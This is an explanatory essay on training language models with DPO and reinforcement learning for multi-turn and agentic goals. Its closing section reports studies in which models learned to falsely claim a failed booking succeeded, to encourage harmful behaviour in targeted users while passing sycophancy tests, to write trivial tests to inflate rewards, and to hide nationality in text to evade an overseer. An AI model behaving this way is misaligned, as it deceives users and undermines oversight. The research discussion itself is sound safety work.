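Researchers use "long-horizon" for three situations. The first is a single long response, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for school problems and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. The second is a conversation in which a user's replies come between the model's. The third is a task with many tool calls, where a program or website returns something after each call. Zhang puts these tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one setup in which agents repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

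Whether the model writes all of the text matters more for the DPO loss than how long the text is. A 30,000-token solution can be much longer than a ten-turn conversation, but the model writes every token of the solution. In conversations and tool tasks, some of the text comes from users or tools, and the model often can't predict it with certainty.

"Interactive" can describe training in which the policy generates new responses as it learns, as in online DPO, or a goal that the policy reaches through another party's responses. Online DPO on single replies is interactive only in the first sense, while offline DPO on stored customer-service conversations involves only the second.

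### One prompt, one decision

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem with a horizon of one. The policy chooses one whole response and receives a score, and then the episode ends. The formula for π\* therefore needs no term for later events, and β log *Z*(*x*) cancels because both responses share a prompt.

A long conversation in the prompt doesn't lengthen the horizon, because the model still generates only the next reply. The loss depends on later turns only if the labeler took them into account.

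### Treating each token as an action

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q\** that the DPO loss also has a multi-step interpretation. They treat each token as an action. The state *s* is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and choosing token *a* always leads to the state *s′*, which is *s* with *a* appended. Each token can earn a score *r*(*s*, *a*), though in many tasks only the last one does.

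Let *V*(*s*) be the value of a state, meaning the highest expected future score, minus the KL penalty, that any policy can achieve from there. A finished response has no future, so its value is zero. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

A token's log-ratio thus reflects its immediate score plus the change in value that it brings about. When these equations are added over a whole response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

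$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=R-V(s_0),$$

where *R* is the total score and *s*₀ is the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same *V*(*s*₀), which equals β log *Z*(*x*), so it cancels as before. The token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the response, so the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

For example, suppose β = 1 and a model starts a problem by choosing method X or method Y, and the reference model chooses each half the time. After X, the reference model finishes correctly half the time, for a score of 2, and otherwise scores 0. Y always scores 0. The value is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43 after choosing X, 0 after choosing Y, and 0.95 before the choice.

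| Choice | Log-ratio under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Method X | +0.48 |
| Method Y | −0.95 |
| Correct finish after X | +0.57 |
| Wrong finish after X | −1.43 |

Choosing X earns no score, but its log-ratio is positive because X makes a correct finish possible. The log-ratios for X and the correct finish add up to 1.05, which is the score of 2 minus the starting value of 0.95. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss can therefore favor an early choice because of its later consequences.

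Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level score in this way, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the two responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, and that each token leads to a known next state. Text that the model writes on its own meets these conditions, so the DPO loss can represent the goal of a single response of any length.

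### Finding the tokens that mattered

Representing the right policy is easier than learning it from a limited number of pairs. Learning it requires credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused an outcome, but the DPO loss contains only the sum of the log-ratios in each response. If a rejected solution has 500 tokens and one arithmetic error, halving the probability of the error lowers the loss as much as halving the probability of a harmless token. The model can learn to distinguish the error from the harmless token only through other pairs and the way the network generalizes.

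*From r to Q\** gives some evidence that DPO can assign credit to individual tokens. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, scored two summaries of a post about a job offer. One was correct. The other changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The tokens' log-ratios marked both errors and changed little elsewhere. A search that kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step improved win rates by 10 to 15%, which is indirect evidence of the same ability. Larger searches produced very long summaries and lower win rates. *From r to Q\** describes its evidence on credit assignment as qualitative and calls for larger studies.

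Examples from mathematics are less encouraging. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) examined wrong solutions to problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. One solution wrongly calculated "4 less than a dozen" as 4 times (12 − 4). The log-ratios of a model trained with ordinary DPO did not highlight the error, while those of a model trained on pairs built around wrong steps did. These are also selected examples.

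Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on performance in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*. Their method, OREO, trains a separate network to estimate *V*(*s*) and enforces the relation between values and log-ratios from every token onward, whereas DPO enforces it only for the whole response. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on MATH was 47.5% after SFT, 49.2% after DPO and 52.5% after OREO. DPO also did worse than imitating only the successful solutions, which gave 50.3%.

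OREO also learns from unpaired solutions, so credit assignment may not explain its whole advantage. In a closer test, a variant of OREO that enforced the relation only from the start of the response, as DPO does, did worse than OREO. Enforcing the relation once per reasoning step worked about as well as once per token, which suggests that identifying the faulty step is enough. The separate network also marked errors more clearly than the policy's log-ratios did. When one solution wrongly added $50 and $30, the estimated value fell from 0.82 to 0.39, while the log-ratios for that step changed much less.

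### When the next state is uncertain

The token-level argument assumes that the next state is known. When the policy asks a user a question or searches the web, the next state includes text that the policy didn't choose. The optimal log-ratio for an action then depends on the average value of the states that might follow, but a recorded trajectory contains only the state that did follow.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what this does to the derivation. If *V* of the final state is defined as the total reward, a trajectory's reward is

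$$R(\tau)=V(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

*V*(*s*₀) still cancels between two trajectories with the same prompt. The first sum contains the log-ratios that DPO compares. The last sum measures luck by adding, at each step, the value of what happened minus the average value of what could have happened. This sum usually differs between two trajectories, so it doesn't cancel, and the DPO loss has no term for it.

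Xiong and colleagues point out that putting the probability of the whole trajectory into the DPO loss looks right but doesn't always lead to the optimal policy. The trajectory's probability includes the probability of each reply from the environment. In any given state, a reply has the same probability under the policy and the reference model, so these probabilities cancel and leave a sum of log-ratios for the model's own actions.

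The log-ratios must also exclude text written by the environment, such as tool outputs. If they include it, training can fit the labels by raising the probability the model assigns to favorable outputs, which doesn't make the tool any more likely to return them in use.

The luck term disappears if the environment is predictable. Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve math problems by writing Python code, and the same code normally returns the same result, so they could use the DPO loss on whole trajectories. They say that the loss is biased for conversations with a person or another language model. They suggest estimating the luck term with a value network, but note that this would make DPO less distinct from reinforcement learning.

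*From r to Q\** suggests that DPO on full trajectories could teach a web-browsing agent how best to explore. Its theorem supports this only if the websites respond predictably. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, where they write that a multi-turn method must deal with the tokens a human writes between the model's turns, which the model can't control.

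If luck affects both trajectories in the same way, whatever the actions, it acts like random label noise and mostly shrinks the margins rather than changing which action DPO favors. Luck is more likely to change the favored action when one action is riskier than the other. Luck also grows with the number of steps. Its variance adds up, so after 16 equally unpredictable steps the typical luck is four times as large as after one.

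### A sure payoff against a gamble

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. B's average reward is 4, which is 3 more than A's. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B by e³, or about 20.

Now suppose the labels compare the outcome of one use of A with the outcome of one use of B, and follow the Bradley-Terry model. When B pays 10, it wins almost every comparison. When it pays 0, it still wins 27% of the time. Overall, B wins

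$$0.4\,\sigma(10-1)+0.6\,\sigma(0-1)=0.400+0.161=56.1\%$$

of comparisons. The DPO loss contains only the log-ratios of A and B, so its best margin is the log-odds of 56.1%. DPO multiplies the odds of B by 1.28 instead of 20.

The problem is worse when the labels have no noise. If the higher payoff always wins, B wins only 40% of comparisons, so DPO makes B less likely even though it is the better action. In the table, the reference model chooses each action half the time.

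| Training with β = 1 | Odds of B multiplied by | Share of B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 1 | 50% | 2.50 |
| Optimal policy for the true payoffs | 20.1 | 95% | 3.86 |
| DPO, Bradley-Terry labels | 1.28 | 56% | 2.68 |
| DPO, noise-free labels | 0.67 | 40% | 2.20 |

Even with noise-free labels, DPO performs worse than the reference model. A smaller β makes the mistake larger, and at β = 0.1 the share of B falls to 1.7%. More comparisons don't help, since the win rates in the example are already exact. Online DPO doesn't help either if it labels single outcomes, because new samples of A and B have the same win rates. Online training can therefore still fail on goals that depend on an unpredictable environment.

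A reward model can do better if its input includes the outcomes. Under Bradley-Terry labels, a payoff of 1 beats 0 in 73.1% of comparisons and a payoff of 10 beats 1 in 99.988%. The log-odds of these rates are 1 and 9, which are the true differences in payoff. Reinforcement learning can then sample B repeatedly and average the reward model's scores, which gives B an expected payoff 3 higher than A's. In practice the larger difference would be hard to estimate, because a payoff of 1 beats 10 only about once in 8,100 comparisons.

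The reward model also fails when the labels are noise-free, because they rank 10 above 1 and 1 above 0 without giving the sizes of the differences. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for these outcomes fit every label but give B an average of only 0.8, so reinforcement learning would choose A. The reward model also loses its advantage over DPO if it is given only the action, because it then learns from the same 56% win rate.

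The same thing happened in the earlier example of raters who wanted different things, where the comparisons barely showed how strong the minority's preference was. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) traces this problem to information hidden from the learner, which tends to make a single score per response underweight very high and very low utilities. In the gamble, the hidden information is the payoff.

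### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The example assumes that raters judge the outcome. A rater who knew the odds might instead judge whether the choice was sensible, and would then favor B even when it yielded nothing. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on this possibility by assuming that preferences follow regret, the amount by which an action falls short of the best behavior available in that state. It proves that, under this assumption, a loss much like DPO's, with a sum of log-probabilities for each trajectory, recovers the optimal policy from unlimited data, even in an unpredictable environment.

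In the gamble, B's expected advantage of 3 would give it 95% of the labels, and the DPO loss would raise its odds 20-fold, as it should. The earlier error therefore comes from combining the DPO loss with labels based on outcomes.

Hejna and colleagues argue that people often do judge decisions. Suppose robots earn a reward only for reaching a goal. Two robots fail to reach it, but one moved toward the goal and the other moved away. Their rewards are equal, yet most people would prefer the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) compares the two assumptions and shows that the same fitting procedure learns rewards if raters judge outcomes and advantages if they judge decisions. A reward model can therefore also be wrong if it is trained on judgments about decisions as though they were about rewards.

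Decisions in a long task are hard to judge because the rater has to estimate how well each action would usually have turned out. Automatic labels are usually based on the result instead. For example, a test suite checks whether the finished program works, so a program that works by luck gets the same label as one that works by design.

### Comparing individual steps

Labeling each step separately avoids the problem only if the two steps being compared start from the same state. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, explain that the partition function *Z*(*s*) depends on the current state. Both trajectories have the same *Z* at the start of a task. After the first action and reply, the trajectories are usually in different states, so the two values of *Z* no longer cancel.

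Suppose that every action in one state leads to a score of 5, while in another state, as after method X, half the reference model's actions score 2 and half score 0. With β = 1, the optimal log-ratio is 0 for every action in the first state, because they are all equally good, and 0.57 for the better action in the second. A Bradley-Terry rater would prefer a step that leads to 5 over one that leads to 2 95% of the time, but the optimal policy's log-ratios imply a probability of only 36% for that preference. Fitting the label would push the policy to favor one action in the first state over the others, even though all of them lead to the same score.

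If both steps follow the same history, *Z*(*s*) cancels. The label should then reflect how well each step turns out on average, which may require several continuations of each. In the gamble, Bradley-Terry labels based on average payoffs would rank the step averaging 4 above the step averaging 1 about 95% of the time, and DPO would learn the right odds.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues propose a different loss for whole trajectories and call it a good approximation. They concede that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimize the reinforcement learning objective in dynamic multi-turn environments. That claim is too broad if it includes losses for raters who judge decisions, because Hejna and colleagues' theorem covers that case.

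### Guessing or asking

In conversations, raters may also label a reply without seeing the later turns. Shani and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer a question well. Asking for details may be the better reply, but a rater can't tell without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next.

Suppose a user asks who won the cup and could mean any of three competitions with equal probability. A guess is right a third of the time, while a clarifying question takes an extra turn but leads to the right answer 90% of the time. Raters who see only the next reply compare what looks like a complete answer with a question that gives no answer. If 70% of them pick the guess, DPO with β = 1 multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by 0.43.

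Users could instead compare finished conversations, preferring the one that ends with the right answer, or the shorter one if both or neither do. Asking wins when it succeeds and the guess is wrong, which happens in 0.9 × ⅔ = 60% of comparisons. DPO then multiplies the odds of asking by 1.5. The loss is the same in both cases, and only the labels have changed. A reward model trained on the per-turn labels would also favor guessing, so RLHF would have the same fault.

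Labels on whole conversations still depend partly on luck. If the user could mean only two competitions, a clarifying question would win only 45% of comparisons against a guess, even though it would lead to the right answer 90% of the time and the guess only 50%. When both lead to the right answer, the guess wins only because it saves a turn, but the label gives this small advantage the same weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

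Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested how the choice of preference labels affects DPO training. Three models wrote several clarifying questions about each factual query. In one condition, a reward model trained on single-turn preferences ranked the questions. In the other, simulated users who interpreted the query differently answered each question, and the question's rank depended on how many of these users then received the answer they expected. The scores below are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the final answers match the expected ones.

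| Model | SFT | DPO, single-turn labels | DPO, labels from later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on the outcome one exchange later raised every model's score by at least 5 points, while single-turn labels clearly helped one model and lowered another's score. The outcome labels also suit the DPO loss unusually well, because all the questions start from the same query and averaging over users who mean different things by it removes much of the luck from the labels.

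These pairs compared questions only with other questions, so the results concern which question to ask, not whether to ask one. The paper's claim that raters prefer a complete but presumptuous answer is a conjecture. A separate experiment used training pairs that also included direct answers, with ties going to the direct answer. After this training, Llama 2 asked more often, averaging 1.56 turns per query instead of 1.12, and its score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. This experiment did not include a comparison with single-turn labels.

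### What reinforcement learning does differently

Replacing DPO with ordinary RLHF doesn't give a model a multi-step goal, because RLHF as usually practiced is also single-turn, since its reward model scores one reply. Shani and colleagues say that work on both RLHF and direct preference methods has concentrated on this setting, and Hejna and colleagues observe that real conversations violate its assumption of a single step.

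The difference is that reinforcement learning can use a multi-step reward without any change to that reward. Its objective is the average reward of whole trajectories, and the basic rule for improving it, leaving out the KL penalty, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The rule doesn't require knowing the probabilities of the environment's replies, because they don't depend on the policy's weights. Luck still affects *R*(τ), but here it averages out. Over 100 uses of B in the gamble, the average payoff will usually lie between 3 and 5, and more uses bring it closer to 4. DPO first turns each outcome into a win or a loss, and averaging these leads to a 56% win rate, however many there are.

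*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adapts GRPO to multi-turn tasks by splitting each trajectory into separate responses and giving each response the trajectory's final reward.

This method can be given the right goal, but it assigns credit crudely. As Zhang notes, dozens of correct actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 receive the same penalty as the call itself. *RTPO* (2026) adds that the final reward also depends on chance events after a given turn and on the situation that earlier turns created, so it does not isolate that turn's effect. GRPO compares trajectories that began with the same query, but by a later turn they may be in very different situations, which makes the comparison a poor measure of that turn. PPO's critic can help if its estimates are accurate. Credit assignment is difficult for both reinforcement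 learning and DPO. In reinforcement learning, the difficulty mainly makes training noisy and increases the number of samples needed, whereas the DPO loss leaves out luck, which causes an error that remains even with unlimited data.

Training on fixed records of past tasks adds a problem that no loss can solve alone. Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical logs of text, actions and rewards, although the same action raises the expected reward by a half in one world and lowers it by a half in the other. The worlds can't be told apart from the logs because a hidden circumstance determined which action was taken. This can happen when the people who produced the logs knew things that the transcript leaves out. Trying both actions from the same starting state would reveal the difference, but that requires access to the environment, or to a simulator that can return to that state.

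## Goals reached through conversation

Some goals depend on how another person responds. A tutor has to find out how a student learns, and a writing assistant has to find out what the user wants to say. One reply rarely achieves such a goal, and a record of past conversations shows only how people responded to the replies they actually received.

### Why logged conversations mislead

The usual way to apply DPO to a conversation is to treat the earlier turns as the prompt and train on the last reply. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain that this can fail because the earlier turns came from whichever model produced the log. In use, the trained policy continues conversations shaped by its own replies, and people would respond differently to those than to the logged model's. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift.

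The mismatch grows with every turn. Suppose the tutor in the log asked a question in 10% of its turns, while the new policy asks one in 80%. The tutor's first four turns are then all questions in 41% of the new policy's conversations but only 0.01% of the logged ones, so the log contains almost no evidence about how students respond after four questions in a row. This is the coverage problem again, but the data must now cover histories as well as responses. Gao and colleagues' performance guarantee has a separate constant for each.

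A developer therefore needs new conversations between the current policy and a user. Most of the methods below simulate the user with another language model.

### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues' multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) compares conversations only after they have ended. The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting context, and a preference model estimates the probability that one is better than the other. This model doesn't assign scores, so the preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, as in Nash learning from human feedback.

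To turn a judgment of a whole conversation into a signal for each turn, MTPO uses a preference-based Q-function. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the expected result of taking an action in a state and then following a policy. Here the state *s* is the conversation so far, the action *y* is the next reply, and

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(\text{finished conversation}\succ\pi')-\beta\sum_{\text{turns}}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\Big|\;s,y\Big].$$

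The policy π continues from the current point, but its opponent π′ starts a new conversation. Suppose a lesson has gone badly and the student is confused. Asking a question might give the lesson a 40% chance of beating a new one, while continuing to lecture might give it a 25% chance. The question is the better reply, but both figures are below 50% because a new lesson might avoid the confusion. Comparing only the two replies would not show that the earlier turns were poor.

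With η as the step size and the current policy π_*t* as its own opponent, each update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_t(y\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\;\exp\big(\eta\,Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,y)\big).$$

This update favors replies that lead to better conversations than the policy usually produces, while pulling the policy toward the reference model. Shani and colleagues prove that exact updates with a shrinking step size converge to the desired policy. In practice, a critic has to estimate the values.

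Their main test, Education Dialogue, pairs a teacher with a student who learns best in a particular way, such as through discussion, which the teacher doesn't know at the start. Small T5 models played both parts. For the single-turn baseline, a language model compared two replies at one turn and considered their likely effect on the whole conversation. Multi-turn RLHF instead fitted a reward model to comparisons of finished conversations. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO whose opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison:

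| Comparison | Win rate, 770 million parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The judge assessed clarity, enthusiasm and student participation, and its instructions explicitly excluded whether the student understood the topic. The results therefore show that the conversations were better by those standards, but not that students learned more. The experiment also had no DPO baseline.

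Another baseline is more relevant to DPO. Shani and colleagues continued the conversation to its end from each of two replies before judging which reply was better, but trained on the resulting labels turn by turn. With a smaller judge, RLHF on these look-ahead labels won only 48.5% of comparisons against RLHF on ordinary single-turn labels, and 40.8% against multi-turn RLHF. They suggest that such labels become biased as the policy changes. For example, a question may be judged unhelpful because the old policy handled the answer poorly, even though the new policy would handle it well.

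### Two continuations from the same point

REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, needs no critic. It uses the same algebra as DPO at each turn of a conversation. If a KL penalty keeps the next policy close to the current one, the best next policy is proportional to π_*t*(*y* | *s*) exp(η*Q*(*s*, *y*)). The partition function depends only on the history *s*, so it cancels between two replies to that history:

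$$\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]=Q(s,y)-Q(s,y').$$

The Q-values are unknown, but the final score of a conversation is an unbiased estimate of the Q-value of any reply in it. REFUEL therefore works as follows:

1. The current policy talks with a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The method returns to a randomly chosen turn, where the policy writes a different reply and continues to the end.
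3. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
4. Training adjusts the policy by least squares, so that the left side of the equation matches the difference in scores.
5. The updated policy generates a new set of conversations, and the process repeats.

Least squares estimates the average difference in payoff, so chance variation in individual outcomes cancels out. In the earlier gamble, B's payoff exceeds A's by 9 in 40% of cases and falls short by 1 in the rest, an average difference of 3. With η = 1, REFUEL would multiply the odds of B by the correct factor, e³, or about 20. DPO on the same outcomes multiplied them by only 1.28.

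Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained models' results with the starting model's on 500 test prompts. The DPO runs differed in where the earlier turns came from and which replies they trained the model on.

| Training | Source of earlier turns | Replies trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average over 5 turns |
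|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Dataset | Last turn, fixed pairs | 51.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| DPO | Dataset | Last turn, fresh pairs | 56.2% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO | Dataset | Any turn, scored at the end | 57.4% | 49.2% | 52.7% |
| DPO | Current policy | Last turn, fresh pairs | 56.8% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| REFUEL, two rounds | Current policy | Any turn, scored at the end | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

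Offline DPO on the last turn made the model worse on average than it was before training. Fresh replies, fresh histories and scoring at the end each helped somewhat, though with 500 prompts each single-turn figure has a standard error of about 2 points. REFUEL had the clearest advantage at turn 5.

REFUEL also replaces DPO's loss, and Gao and colleagues didn't test DPO with fresh histories and end-of-conversation scores together. REBEL, a single-turn method with the same loss as REFUEL, is a cleaner comparison. It averaged 54.2% with either fresh histories or end-of-conversation scores alone, while REFUEL, which combines them, averaged 56.6%.

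In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing conversations and stayed the same whatever the model said. REFUEL had a win rate of 82.8% on HH-RLHF, compared with 80.2% for the best alternative. On UltraInteract, a set of conversations about reasoning tasks, it had a win rate of 79.6%, compared with 73.4% for the best alternative. Since the questions were fixed, the model must have improved by handling its own earlier answers better, not by drawing better responses out of the user.

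### Putting the later turns into DPO's labels

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, kept the DPO loss and changed how they ranked replies. Their multiturn-aware reward for a reply *m* is the average score of the conversations that might follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid s,g)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{later turns}}\big[R^*(\text{whole conversation}\mid g)\big],$$

where *g* is the user's goal. The score *R\** combines task success with a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a goal that the assistant couldn't see. To limit the cost, each simulation ran for only a few turns.

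In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. In another, the assistant first asked about the details. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher, but the multiturn-aware reward was higher for the question, especially when the simulation ran for two or three further turns, because by then the assistant had used the answers to write correct code.

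Wu and colleagues ranked replies to the same conversation history by this reward and used the rankings to train Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. In the online versions, the model being trained took part in the simulations.

| Training | Documents: similarity to target (BLEU) | Coding: tests passed | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| None, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
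| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |

Even offline DPO did better than SFT on every task. PPO was best at documents and coding, while online DPO was best at mathematics. These results don't settle whether PPO or online DPO is the better algorithm, because PPO started from the SFT model and online DPO started from the offline DPO model. Online DPO's lead over PPO in mathematics was also only seven problems out of 200.

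On an unfamiliar task, the trained model also sought clarification of 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%, because it asked for unnecessary clarification more often. Zhang, Knox and Choi broke ties in favor of direct answers to discourage such requests.

In a study with 201 people, each participant wrote a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. The study shows that the whole method helped real people, but it didn't test a model trained on immediate rewards, so it can't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

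CollabLLM shows that the ordinary DPO loss can train a model toward a goal several turns away if the preference labels rank replies to the same conversation history by their later outcomes, averaged over several continuations.

Generating such labels takes a lot of computation. Suppose a developer simulates three continuations of each reply, and each continuation lasts two turns. Labeling one pair then takes 24 generated messages and six scored conversations. With ten-turn continuations, it takes 120 messages. A short window requires fewer messages but misses anything that happens after it ends. The labels also describe how the conversation would go under the policy that generated the continuations, so they become outdated as the policy changes.

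Several later methods use similar labels. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) applies offline DPO to pairs of tutor replies, ranked by whether a simulated student would answer the next question correctly and by whether the reply follows good teaching practice. The second criterion matters because a tutor could otherwise succeed by giving the answer away. The paper reports more correct next answers but calls for work with real students. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) generates several replies at each turn, simulates a fixed number of further steps for each, and builds preference pairs from an evaluator's scores.

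*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) uses DPO to train both the coach and the simulated client. It keeps only pairs in which one reply is better on at least one of several measures and worse on none, so the measures don't have to be weighted against each other. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses GRPO and a learned user simulator that also produces private thoughts and reactions. The method turns these into coaching notes on individual replies, which give the agent more detailed feedback than a single score for the conversation.

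### How far simulated users can stand in for people

A policy trained with a simulated user can learn habits that work only on that simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the simulator. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant with GRPO. In one run, they prompted a 14-billion-parameter model to play the user, and in another, they first fine-tuned that model on what real people had written to chatbots.

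Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same simulator. The gain disappeared in a study with 283 real people, where this assistant won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

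A larger role-playing model didn't help, whereas the fine-tuned simulator worked better at 32 billion parameters than at 14 billion on WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and its assistant helped real people. The two experiments used different models, training methods and rewards, so role-play evidently can work, but not reliably. The measurements differed too, with Suh and colleagues' participants picking the better reply at every turn and Wu and colleagues' participants also rating the finished document.

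*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators provided more information up front and objected less when things went wrong, and as judges they often gave higher ratings than people did. These differences could distort look-ahead labels. If a simulated user gives every detail in the first message, a clarifying question gains nothing, and training may teach the model not to ask.

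User simulators are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting individuals. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models and ranked them, and GPT-4o then played each participant. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, its overall ranking of the models matched the human one. But it picked the same favorite as the person it was imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own numerical ratings agreed with their top choices 69% of the time.

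### The case for a short horizon

Training a model for goals that take many turns to reach also gives it more ways to reach them, including ways that users would not want. In another test, Shani and colleagues rewarded a simulated car dealer for selling at the highest price, which is worse for the customer. MTPO did about as well as reinforcement learning on price.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when the goal is the user's approval. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on simulated users' positive and negative feedback, using KTO, a method that learns from individually rated examples instead of pairs. In one setting, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support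 for harmful behavior such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from the conversation and target them, while behaving normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. In the booking task, filtering harmful examples out of the training data stopped the model from lying, but it began to talk users out of booking instead.

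These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the results are more about feedback that a model can manipulate than about long horizons. Williams and colleagues expect better long-horizon training to make manipulation more effective. Their runs of up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, limits the horizon on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its immediate reward plus everything expected to follow. MONA leaves out what follows and adds an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action looks for the future:

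$$\max_a\; r(s,a)+r_{\text{approval}}(s,a).$$

The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini model had to write tests for a programming task and then code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its code earned high rewards but did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA stopped the code's reward from influencing how the model wrote the tests, which lowered the measured reward but led to better code.

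Another experiment shows why the source of approval matters. The model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the correct decision in this artificial dataset. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone, for example describing the same finances less favorably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when a language model judged the rewriting step. The model hid nationality in the text again when approval instead came from having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the copy's decision.

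DPO with look-ahead labels trains one reply at a time, as MONA does, but the labels reward whatever led to a good simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues rank outcomes simulated with the AI's own policy as the fifth safest of six sources of approval, and say that using them gives up most of MONA's benefits. DPO on raters' judgments of single replies is closer to what they recommend, provided the raters consider whether a reply will be useful later.

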